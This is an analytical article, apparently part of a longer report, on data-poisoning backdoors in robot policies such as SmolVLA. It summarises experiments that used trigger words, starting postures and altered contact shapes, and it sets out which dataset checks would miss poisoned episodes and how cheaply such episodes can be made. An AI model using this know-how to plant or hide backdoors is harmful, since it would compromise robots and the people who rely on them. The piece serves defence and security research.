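A contributor doesn't need a well-known name to reach many users. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026), by a different group from the one behind RoboDrop, examines how people share 3D objects for robot simulators. It describes two accounts with no stated affiliation on unnamed general-purpose dataset platforms. Each had published a single dataset of such objects, and the two datasets had 37,100 and 12,522 downloads.

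Neither dataset was reported to be malicious, and both contained 3D objects, not robot recordings. Download counts can overstate the number of users, since one person or script may download a dataset many times. The counts matter less for pooled robot data, because a poisoned community dataset could affect everyone who uses a policy even if only the policy's builder downloaded it, and only once.

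The paper also shows how a file can pass the usual checks and still teach a robot the wrong thing. Simulators store two shapes for each object, one for drawing it and another for calculating contact with the robot. Xu, Xiao and colleagues changed only the contact shape, so a mug could look normal on the screen while the simulated gripper touched a differently shaped object.

Policies trained in simulation to pick up nine household objects with altered contact shapes succeeded 89% of the time on average in that simulation. A developer would have had little reason to worry. With the correct shapes, the policies' success rate was 56 percentage points lower than that of policies trained on unaltered objects. On a real robot, the average drop was 62 points across three objects.

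The researchers also examined the platforms' published review rules, which mainly covered malware, copyright and file formats. None described a check that an object's two shapes matched. Similarly, the Hub's documentation doesn't describe a check that a robot demonstration matches its label.

It is unknown whether anyone has uploaded a deliberately poisoned robot dataset to the Hub. The two malicious uploads that ReversingLabs found were models containing hidden code. Poisoned demonstrations need no code, so a malware scan would miss them. A lack of reported cases would therefore be only weak evidence that none have been uploaded.

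## Experiments that poisoned SmolVLA's training data

Several groups have poisoned robot datasets and trained SmolVLA on them. In the most informative experiment, Bühler and Schutera (*!Imperio, smolVLA*, 2026) investigated how few poisoned episodes it takes to put a backdoor into a policy that controls a real SO-101 arm.

### Three bad episodes among 320

The robot had to pick up a blue Lego brick from a random spot and put it on a black square within 30 seconds. An operator familiar with the arm recorded 400 demonstrations of 15 seconds each. Bühler and Schutera used 320 for training and the other 80 for testing.

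They started from the public version of SmolVLA, which had already been trained on community datasets, and fine-tuned it on the 320 clean episodes for 100,000 steps. They then trained three versions of this policy for another 40,000 steps each: one on the clean episodes alone, one with a single poisoned episode added, and one with three added.

In a poisoned episode, the instruction contained a trigger word and the recorded actions sent the arm to one fixed posture, whatever the task. The aim was to stop the robot from working whenever somebody used the word. Bühler and Schutera made these episodes by altering clean ones, so an attacker would not have to record anything new.

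Each version had 120 attempts on the real arm, for a total of 360. For each version, the instruction was normal in 30 attempts and contained the trigger word at the beginning, middle or end in the other 90.

| Poisoned episodes | Success with a normal instruction (30 attempts) | Success with the trigger word (90 attempts) | Rough 95% range with the trigger word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% (25 successes) | 20–38% |
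| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% (6 successes) | 3–14% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% (no successes) | 0–4% |

With three poisoned episodes, the robot never completed the task when the word was present. This was true wherever the word appeared, although the poisoned episodes had always put it in the same position.

### How much did a single episode do?

The unpoisoned policy's success rate also fell when the odd word appeared, from about 50% to 27.8%, although it had never seen the word in training.

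For one poisoned episode, Bühler and Schutera's discussion compares 6.7% with the 50% for normal instructions, a gap of 43 points, but about half of that gap already existed in the unpoisoned policy. The fair comparison is with the unpoisoned policy's 27.8%, a drop of 21 points, which one of the paper's figure captions reports. For three poisoned episodes, the fair comparison is 27.8% with zero.

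Bühler and Schutera list the baseline drop among their limitations and suggest that the model may not perform well with unfamiliar wording. This is slightly surprising because every training episode showed the same task, so the policy could have done well without using the instruction. The drop suggests that the wording did affect the policy, though with so few attempts the true drop could be anywhere from about 2 to 42 points.

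Luck in the attempts alone is unlikely to explain the 21-point difference between the clean and one-episode versions. If the attempts were independent, the 95% range for the difference is about 11 to 32 points. A bigger doubt is that each row of the table comes from a single trained policy. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two policies trained on the same clean data might react quite differently to a word that neither has seen. Measuring this variation would require several training runs at each poison level.

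The experiment also didn't test a second unusual word. If the one-episode policy's success rate fell to about 7% with any unfamiliar word, the poisoned episode would have made the policy more fragile in general, without teaching it a particular trigger. If success stayed near 28% with other words, the case for a real backdoor would be much stronger.

These doubts matter less for the result with three poisoned episodes. A policy with a true success rate of 27.8% would almost never fail 90 times in a row. The policy's predicted actions also matched the posture taught by the poisoned episodes, and random variation in training would be very unlikely to produce that posture.

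The evidence that the backdoor leaves normal behaviour unchanged is weaker than it appears. With 30 attempts, an observed success rate of 50% is consistent with a true rate of about 33% to 67%, and the experiment could not reliably detect a 25-point difference between two versions. The poison probably did little damage, but the experiment could have missed a moderate loss. An owner could miss it too, since this robot failed half the time anyway.

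### A robot that freezes and a robot that misses

Bühler and Schutera also tested the policies on the 80 held-out episodes. They compared each policy's predicted joint angles with the recorded ones, then rescaled the average error so that the best result in the whole experiment scored 1 and the worst scored 0.

With a normal instruction, all three versions scored about 0.94. With the trigger word, the version trained on three poisoned episodes scored 0.17 because it predicted the fixed posture instead of a path to the brick. The version trained on one poisoned episode still scored 0.94, but it failed 84 of 90 attempts on the real arm.

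A policy can plan a nearly correct movement and still fail. If the gripper closes a centimetre to the left of the brick, the average error over six joints and 15 seconds barely changes, but the arm doesn't pick up the brick. The rescaling makes such errors even harder to see, because the frozen policy's large errors set the bottom of the scale and smaller errors all end up close together near the top.

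The score also comes from recorded footage, so the policy gets a correct view at every step, even after an error. On a real arm, each movement changes what the cameras see next, so a small error can grow during an attempt.

An owner would probably investigate an arm that goes to the same posture and stays there whenever a certain word appears. An arm that reaches for a brick and misses looks like any other mediocre policy, so that failure is harder to notice. It is also weaker evidence of a backdoor, because a clean policy confused by an unfamiliar word might miss in the same way.

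### A trigger in the arm's starting posture

*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the robot's joint positions as the trigger instead of a word. The poisoned policies worked when the arm started in its usual posture and failed when it started in a slightly different one.

They trained five policies, including SmolVLA, π0 and ACT, on five real-world tasks with an SO-101. Each task had only 100 recorded samples of 30 seconds, and the poisoning rate was 10%, or roughly ten samples per task. They report 100 trials for each task. These are the results for SmolVLA:

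| Task | Normal success, unpoisoned | Normal success, poisoned | Attack success from the trigger posture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick-and-place | 91.0% | 87.8% | 91.7% |
| Opening a drawer | 89.1% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
| Pressing a button | 91.1% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| Inserting a peg | 93.2% | 91.0% | 92.3% |
| Pushing a tennis ball | 92.3% | 89.1% | 90.2% |

An attack counts as successful if the robot fails the task. Normal success fell by two or three points on each task, which is small enough to be chance, although it happened on all five. The attack success rate ranged from 90.4% to 98.3% across the other four policies.

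Guo and colleagues also tried two earlier attacks that use visible objects as triggers. Against SmolVLA, these worked in only 36% to 71% of cases, depending on the attack and the task. The researchers attribute this to changes in lighting, viewpoint and background, which alter how an object looks but not the joint sensor readings. If they are right, the red mug from the earlier example would be a less reliable trigger than a change of posture.

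However, the experiment didn't test how an unpoisoned policy performs when it starts from the trigger posture. Bühler and Schutera ran the equivalent test with their trigger word, and accounting for the result halved the apparent effect of one poisoned episode. An unpoisoned SmolVLA might also perform poorly from an unfamiliar posture, particularly after training on 100 similar recordings. The trigger postures were fairly subtle, so their unfamiliarity is unlikely to fully explain a failure rate of 90%, but it could explain some of it.

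The OpenVLA result adds to this doubt. The attack succeeded 92% to 95% of the time, even though standard OpenVLA takes an image and an instruction but no joint positions. Guo and colleagues may have added a joint-position input. If they didn't, the policy must have either reacted to seeing the arm in a different place or failed because the arm started in an unfamiliar position.

Some of the figures are also hard to interpret. A hundred pass-or-fail trials can only give whole percentages, so 91.7% must involve some extra averaging that the paper does not explain. In a simulated test on long tasks, the poisoned ACT policy succeeded in 48.3% of normal runs, while the attack success rate was 45.7%. If that rate counted every failure, the policy would have succeeded in 54.3% of runs with the trigger, more often than without it. The overall pattern on the real arm is strong enough to hold despite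 these problems, but the decimal places are not very reliable.

The attacker controls only the data, as in a community upload, and doesn't need to know which model the victim will train. Trigger postures found with one model worked about as well on others. But somebody must put the arm into the trigger posture to set off the backdoor. Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician doing this during calibration. On a hobbyist's desk, anyone that close to the arm has simpler ways to interfere with it. The backdoor may be more likely to be set off there by accident than on purpose, since hobbyists leave their arms in many different postures between sessions.

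In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) poisoned 20% of two public SO-100 datasets and fine-tuned SmolVLA on them. They measured attack success on 100 held-out frames, not in robot runs.

### Making a robot do something else

The attacks on SmolVLA that used a real arm only had to make the policy fail. Making a robot do a different task is harder, because the policy has to reach for the wrong object, grasp it and put it somewhere, correcting itself along the way.

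*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attack on three other VLAs. With 4% of the demonstrations poisoned, OpenVLA carried out the attacker's task in 75% of simulated runs where the trigger was present. With 2% poisoned, it did so in 61%. On a real Franka arm running π0-fast, the attack worked half the time.

Simulation can overstate how well an attack works. In the same study, an earlier attack that makes the gripper let go succeeded in about 94% of simulated runs on π0-fast with a visual trigger, but in only 20% of runs on the real arm.

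Redirection is much less reliable at lower poisoning rates. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen et al., 2026) tested two existing methods on four policies in simulation, with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. The robots completed the attacker's task only 8% to 18% of the time on average. A new method raised the average to 78%, but it requires control over training, which someone who only uploads a dataset does not have.

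Three poisoned episodes in 320 may be enough to stop a robot, but the same share would probably not let a contributor choose what the robot does instead. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different policies and tasks.

### Defences that work while the robot is running

Li and colleagues also tried to defend OpenVLA against their attack, which used a phrase and an object together as the trigger. They changed or checked the poisoned policy's inputs without modifying the policy itself.

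| Defence | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75% |
| Add noise to the camera images | 76% |
| Make small random changes to the instruction | 76% |
| Ask a language model whether the instruction contains a trigger | 55% |
| Add a protective sentence to every instruction | 0% |

The last defence reduced success on normal tasks to zero, despite its apparently perfect result against the attack. The extra sentence probably disrupted the policy, much as an odd word lowered the performance of Bühler and Schutera's unpoisoned SmolVLA. Combining text and image defences did not help either. Using the language model together with image noise left attack success at 56%.

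The joint-state attack was just as hard to stop. Compressing the camera images to half their quality still left the attack with an 86% success rate and made the robot much worse at its normal job. Guo and colleagues had expected compression to fail as a defence because the trigger is not in the images. Removing some of the policy's neurons, a common defence for image classifiers, did not work either.

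*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer defence that does much better against visible triggers. The software measures how uncertain the policy is about each part of the image and compares this pattern with those from a small set of clean runs. If the pattern looks abnormal, it covers small areas of the image in turn. If covering one area restores the normal pattern, it paints over that area before the policy chooses its next action.

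On OpenVLA in simulation, this cut one attack's average success rate from 100% to 7%, while normal performance hardly changed. The method works only on triggers that occupy a small area of the image, so it would not find a word in the instruction or a shift in the starting posture, the two triggers that researchers have shown to work best on SmolVLA with a real arm. Fu and colleagues did not test SmolVLA.

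All of these defences protect a robot whose policy is already poisoned, and none screens a dataset for bad episodes before training, which is when someone who pools community uploads could act.

### Poison in a small set, added last

The SmolVLA experiments are closer to the case of a student who downloads one bad dataset and fine-tunes on it than to that of a builder who pools hundreds of datasets.

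The researchers trained on the poisoned data exactly as the attacker supplied it, without the quality filtering or instruction rewriting that the builders of SmolVLA and MolmoAct2 used.

They also used small datasets in which almost nothing varied. When 320 episodes share one task, one desk and one operator, a policy can easily link an unusual word to an unusual action. In a pooled dataset, the policy has to use words to tell hundreds of tasks apart, and an unusual word stands out less among placeholders such as "task desc". That could make the trigger harder to learn, though nobody has measured the effect.

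Training on a small dataset also repeats each frame more often. Assuming 30 frames a second and 64 examples per step, Bühler and Schutera's last stage of training would use each frame as a starting point about 18 times, and Guo and colleagues' training about 140 times. SmolVLA's pretraining used each frame about five times, so a poisoned episode in its pretraining pool would have fewer chances to influence the policy than one in either experiment.

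Bühler and Schutera kept the clean set at 320 episodes, so their experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned episodes matters or their share of the dataset. Three episodes might be enough in a collection of any size, or an attacker might need about 1% of it, which Bühler and Schutera put at roughly 230 episodes for SmolVLA's pretraining set. They cite research on language models in which a nearly constant number of poisoned samples was enough, but leave open whether this holds for robot policies.

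Finally, the poison came last. Nobody trained the policy on clean data afterwards, whereas most people who download a pretrained policy do exactly that.

### Has anyone poisoned a pretraining corpus?

No published experiment seems to have poisoned a pooled pretraining corpus of robot demonstrations and then tested the resulting policy. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) describes similar pretraining experiments on language-model agents.

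*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha et al., 2026) considers a malicious supplier of robot demonstrations, who is similar to a malicious uploader. The demonstrations are safe to train on directly, and the attack works only if the buyer feeds them into a world model, a model that generates new robot footage or simulates what happens next.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Inject Once Survive Later*. They put a backdoor into a base policy, fine-tuned the policy on clean data as an ordinary user would, and checked whether the backdoor remained. They had full control of the base policy, much more than a dataset contributor has, but they also tested plain data poisoning with a visual trigger for comparison. In simulation, the poisoning attack's average success rate was only 7.8% after OpenVLA was fine-tuned on clean data.

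Zhou and colleagues' own method still had a 95.3% attack success rate after fine-tuning. It hides the backdoor in the parts of the policy that fine-tuning barely changes, mainly those that process images and language. When they put it in the parts that change most, such as the layers that produce actions, attack success after fine-tuning was 10.8%. Fine-tuning also weakened Guo and colleagues' posture trigger when they used it as a harmless watermark, a hidden mark that shows who owns a dataset. The watermark survived light fine-tuning but gradually faded as training went on.

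This matters for SmolVLA because its builders froze the VLM during pretraining. A backdoor from a community dataset would have to be almost entirely in the action expert, which the user retrains. Freezing the VLM may therefore have given some accidental protection, as long as the user's own data is clean and the fine-tuning is long enough. Zhou and colleagues did not test SmolVLA, so this is an inference from policies with different designs.

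MolmoAct2 would get less of this protection. Its VLM was also trained on robot data, so a backdoor could end up in parts of the model that later fine-tuning barely changes. Anyone who runs its SO-100/101 version without fine-tuning skips the training that might remove a backdoor.

A builder who checked every community upload would still depend on the data used to train the VLM. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that policies can inherit backdoors from the models they are built on, and that roboticists often cannot see what data those models were trained on.

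## Which kinds of tampering the existing checks would catch or miss

Nobody seems to have put poisoned robot episodes through the checks that SmolVLA's and MolmoAct2's builders used. The entries in this table are therefore inferences from the builders' and Hugging Face's descriptions of which part of a dataset each check examines. "Structural tests" are automatic tests of a dataset's files and numbers, and the "reward gate" is MolmoAct2's TOPReward filter.

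| What the contributor controls | Hub scanning | Structural tests | Human look at video | Re-annotation | Reward gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction text | Leaked keys only | Whether it exists | Catches a clear mismatch | Replaces it, but the VLM reads it first | May catch a mismatch |
| Video | Known malware only | Missing or broken files | Catches visible failures | Uses it to write the text, rejects nothing | Catches many visible failures |
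| Actions and joint states | Misses | Wrong shape, missing values | Misses changes made after recording | Misses | Misses |
| Metadata | Leaked keys only | Contradictions, but not false claims | May catch a wrong robot or camera name | Misses | Misses |
| Mix of good and bad episodes | Misses | Misses | Depends on how many episodes people watch | Misses | Samples three per dataset |

The Hub column is nearly empty because a bad demonstration contains neither malicious code nor leaked keys.

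Wrong metadata would probably spoil training more often than it would plant a hidden behaviour, because a policy receives little metadata as input. The kinds of tampering in the other four rows matter more for poisoning.

### Text and video

The reward gate compares the video with a text, so it could catch a label that doesn't match. Chen and colleagues scored videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions and rescaled the scores into shares. The correct instruction's share averaged 42%, compared with 5% for a random guess. A wrong label should therefore often lower the score, but some wrong labels would still pass the gate.

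If MolmoAct2's builders ran the gate after re-annotation, as their figures suggest, it never compared the contributor's own words with the video.

A human reviewer and the reward gate check the video for much the same fault, a task that visibly fails. Chen and colleagues warn that the score can be noisy for small objects and precise alignment. A dropped cup should be easy to detect, but a peg that stops just beside its hole should be much harder.

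### The recorded actions

The recorded actions are the least protected part of a dataset. Fang and colleagues rejected datasets with corrupt or missing values, but six ordinary joint angles would pass even if the movement didn't suit the task. A person watching the video wouldn't notice if someone had changed the recorded angles afterwards.

A simple comparison of the follower arm's recorded state with the leader's commands could cover part of this gap. In a teleoperated recording, the state should match the commands a fraction of a second later, apart from small differences when the arm carries a load or presses on something. Once the tables are downloaded, a script could probably check all 10.6 million frames of SmolVLA's pool within minutes.

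Neither SmolVLA nor MolmoAct2 describes such a test. It would catch careless edits and some recording faults, but it couldn't prove that an episode was genuine, because the contributor supplies both sets of numbers. RoboDrop examines the actions more thoroughly but needs a verified reference set.

### The July 2026 attack

The July 2026 attack by Bühler and Schutera used a trigger word to send the arm to one fixed posture. Each of the three poisoned episodes repeated the first observation of a clean episode throughout, so its video was motionless.

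Re-annotation would probably overwrite the trigger, because a nonsense word has no obvious place in the short descriptions that Shukor and colleagues asked Qwen to write or in MolmoAct2's new instructions.

But this protection is accidental. The builders re-annotated to get rid of labels like "task desc", and no one has tested re-annotation as a defence. Both prompts also include the contributor's text, so the labelling VLM might treat a strange word as the name of an object and keep it.

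MolmoAct2's software leaves out any camera whose picture has frozen, and in these episodes every camera would have frozen. Fang and colleagues don't explain what the software does in that case. If it discards the episode, the attack fails. If it sends the prompt without images, the VLM has only the contributor's words as input and is more likely to repeat the trigger. A builder should make sure that the software discards such episodes.

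Removing the trigger also leaves the bad actions in place, so a poisoned episode would pair an ordinary instruction with a command to go to one fixed posture. Three such episodes have about 1,350 frames at 30 frames a second, and all of them look like the start of the task. If the arm in a clean episode visibly leaves its starting position after half a second, the 320 clean episodes contain about 4,800 similar frames. Poisoned frames would then make up roughly 22% of the training frames that look like the start of the task.

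The robot might then sometimes go to the fixed posture without any trigger. That would be a nuisance, but the owner would be much more likely to notice it than a hidden backdoor.

A reviewer who opened one of the poisoned episodes would see a still picture for 15 seconds and should easily spot the tampering. The progress score should also stay low, because the brick never reaches the black square. But a random sample of three from Bühler and Schutera's 323 episodes would include a poisoned one only about 3% of the time. Comparing actions with joint states should expose all three poisoned episodes, since the actions send the arm to a new posture while the repeated observation, which presumably includes the joint readings, shows it not moving.

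A hobbyist who downloads the raw dataset and starts training has neither re-annotation nor the reward gate, so LeRobot passes the contributor's text, including any trigger, to the policy. The hobbyist could take a few seconds to open the file that lists the dataset's task texts. In a dataset with one task, a second version of the instruction with an odd word would stand out. This check wouldn't reveal a trigger in the video or in the arm's posture.

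Re-annotation would be fairly easy to test because Bühler and Schutera have published their code and datasets. Without using a robot, someone could run the poisoned episodes through both builders' prompts and count how many of the new texts still contain the trigger word. Training a policy on the relabelled data would then show whether the fixed posture still does any harm.

### Where the figure of 230 episodes comes from

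Bühler and Schutera's figure of 230 poisoned episodes is about 1% of SmolVLA's pretraining set, the same share they poisoned in their own experiment. At the average of 48 episodes per dataset, this is roughly five datasets.

The projection assumes that the *share* of poisoned episodes determines whether the attack works. If only their number matters, three would be enough.

A third possibility is that the number of times training uses the poisoned frames matters. Bühler and Schutera's last stage used each frame an estimated 18 times, compared with about five in SmolVLA's pretraining. The equivalent number of episodes is then

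$$3 \times \frac{18}{5} \approx 11$$

These estimates don't account for the greater variety of a pooled collection or for what users do with the policy afterwards. The true number could be well above 230, and it may be that no realistic number would work. The projection is best read as an illustration of what 1% means.

### Reasons to take it seriously

An attacker could supply the projected 230 episodes with little effort by altering existing recordings. That number wouldn't look unusual either, because the largest account in SmolVLA's dataset list has 32 datasets. At the average dataset size, that would be about 1,500 episodes, more than six times the projection.

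Research on language models suggests that the projection could be too high. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added training documents in which a trigger string came before gibberish, so that the models would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The robot attack is similar because it also makes a system useless when the trigger appears.

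Souly and colleagues found that an attack using 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size they tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

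It is unclear how far this applies to robots. In most of these comparisons the model grew along with the data, and larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues also found similar results with models of a fixed size, but they only varied the data from half to double the usual amount. Going from Bühler and Schutera's 320 clean episodes to SmolVLA's 22,900 is a 72-fold increase in data with no change in the model.

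### Reasons for doubt

Diluting poisoned examples with clean ones could matter more for robots than for language models. According to Huang and colleagues, a low poisoning rate gives a robot policy few examples of the movement the attacker wants, and training on the many clean examples interferes with learning it. They were trying to redirect the robot to another task, though, and teaching it a single fixed posture should take fewer examples.

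Later fine-tuning is a stronger reason for doubt, because plain data poisoning rarely survived it in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. SmolVLA's frozen VLM may make survival even less likely.

The evidence from language models is more mixed. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakened a backdoor only slowly. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of several models' pretraining text, then trained the models on clean data to run commands on a computer. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

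When the trigger was a rare string, the attack still worked on 10.5% of prompts in a model with 4 billion parameters and 2.1% in one with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a type of ordinary file path, the figures were 92.7% and 13.1%. SmolVLA, with 0.45 billion parameters, is closer in size to the smaller model, while MolmoAct2's VLM was developed from one with 4 billion. If robot policies follow the same trend, which nobody has tested, MolmoAct2 would be more likely than SmolVLA to keep a backdoor.

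There is also no known case of anyone poisoning a community robot dataset. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, warn that open data repositories might be poisoned, but they don't cite a case in robotics. It is hard to see why anyone would do it. Somebody would have to give the robot the trigger word, and the attack would only stop a hobbyist's arm from moving cubes. A policy that ran on many robots in workplaces would be a more attractive target.

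The reasons for doubt seem stronger for SmolVLA as most people use it. They are weaker for a hobbyist who fine-tunes on one bad dataset, and for anyone who runs MolmoAct2's SO-100/101 version without fine-tuning. One per cent of MolmoAct2's community collection is about 380 episodes, or 12 datasets of average size.

### What each remedy would cost and cover

Righetti and Boulanin found no regulation specific to robotics and little guidance on the risks of openness, so builders would have to adopt any remedy voluntarily.

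Pinning each dataset to a fixed version takes almost no effort, but it protects only against changes made after the dataset is selected. Publishing the version IDs would also let outsiders work out exactly which files went into training if someone later discovered a bad dataset.

A limit per contributor is easy to program but discards a lot of data. If SmolVLA's builders had accepted at most five datasets per account, they would have lost 144 of the 532 datasets on the list (27%) from the ten largest accounts alone. Even this limit would have allowed the projected attack, because five average datasets hold about 240 episodes. A limit on episodes would be more precise. Builders could also keep everything and use the largest contributors' data less often in training. None of these measures helps much against a person with several accounts.

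Full re-annotation is feasible, since MolmoAct2 relabelled every episode, but it covers only the instruction text. A better version would have the VLM describe the video before it received the contributor's text, so that it couldn't copy a trigger from that text into its description. Software could then compare the two descriptions and send large disagreements to a person. The training set could still include contributor wording that passed the comparison, which would preserve useful details like "the green bowl".

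A larger random audit may be the best use of human time. If 230 of SmolVLA's 22,900 episodes were poisoned, a random sample of 300 would include at least one poisoned episode about 95% of the time. Watching all 300 from one camera would take 75 minutes. Watching the entire pool would take 98 hours, or about 25 at four times normal speed, which seems modest for a project that used about 30,000 GPU hours. An audit would catch motionless video and visible failures, but not altered actions. It would also probably miss an attack that needed only three episodes, unless the reviewers watched most of the pool.

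A script can check contributors' histories with little effort, and it could direct reviewers to new accounts that upload a lot at once. Excluding contributors with short histories would work badly, because many honest hobbyists upload only one or two small datasets, and they supply the variety that builders want. A good record can also mislead. Righetti and Boulanin mention the attempt to put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression tool distributed with Linux. The account responsible had first spent about two years making useful contributions.

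People who download a finished model can't audit how its builders trained it, as Fu and colleagues point out, so testing the trained policy is the only one of these remedies open to them. Testing covers every row of the table in principle, because poison matters only if it changes what the robot does, but the tester has to guess the trigger, which could be any word, object or posture.

A policy is easier to repair once the trigger is known. The method in *TMT* (2026) runs the policy in matching scenes with and without the trigger, then trains a copy to act in both scenes the way the original acts in the trigger-free one.

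Robot time is a smaller obstacle. Bühler and Schutera's 360 attempts, at up to 30 seconds each, took at most three hours, excluding resets. But even their unpoisoned policy did worse when the instruction contained a strange word, so a drop in performance wouldn't prove that a policy had a backdoor. The tester would need a similar policy trained on trusted data for comparison.
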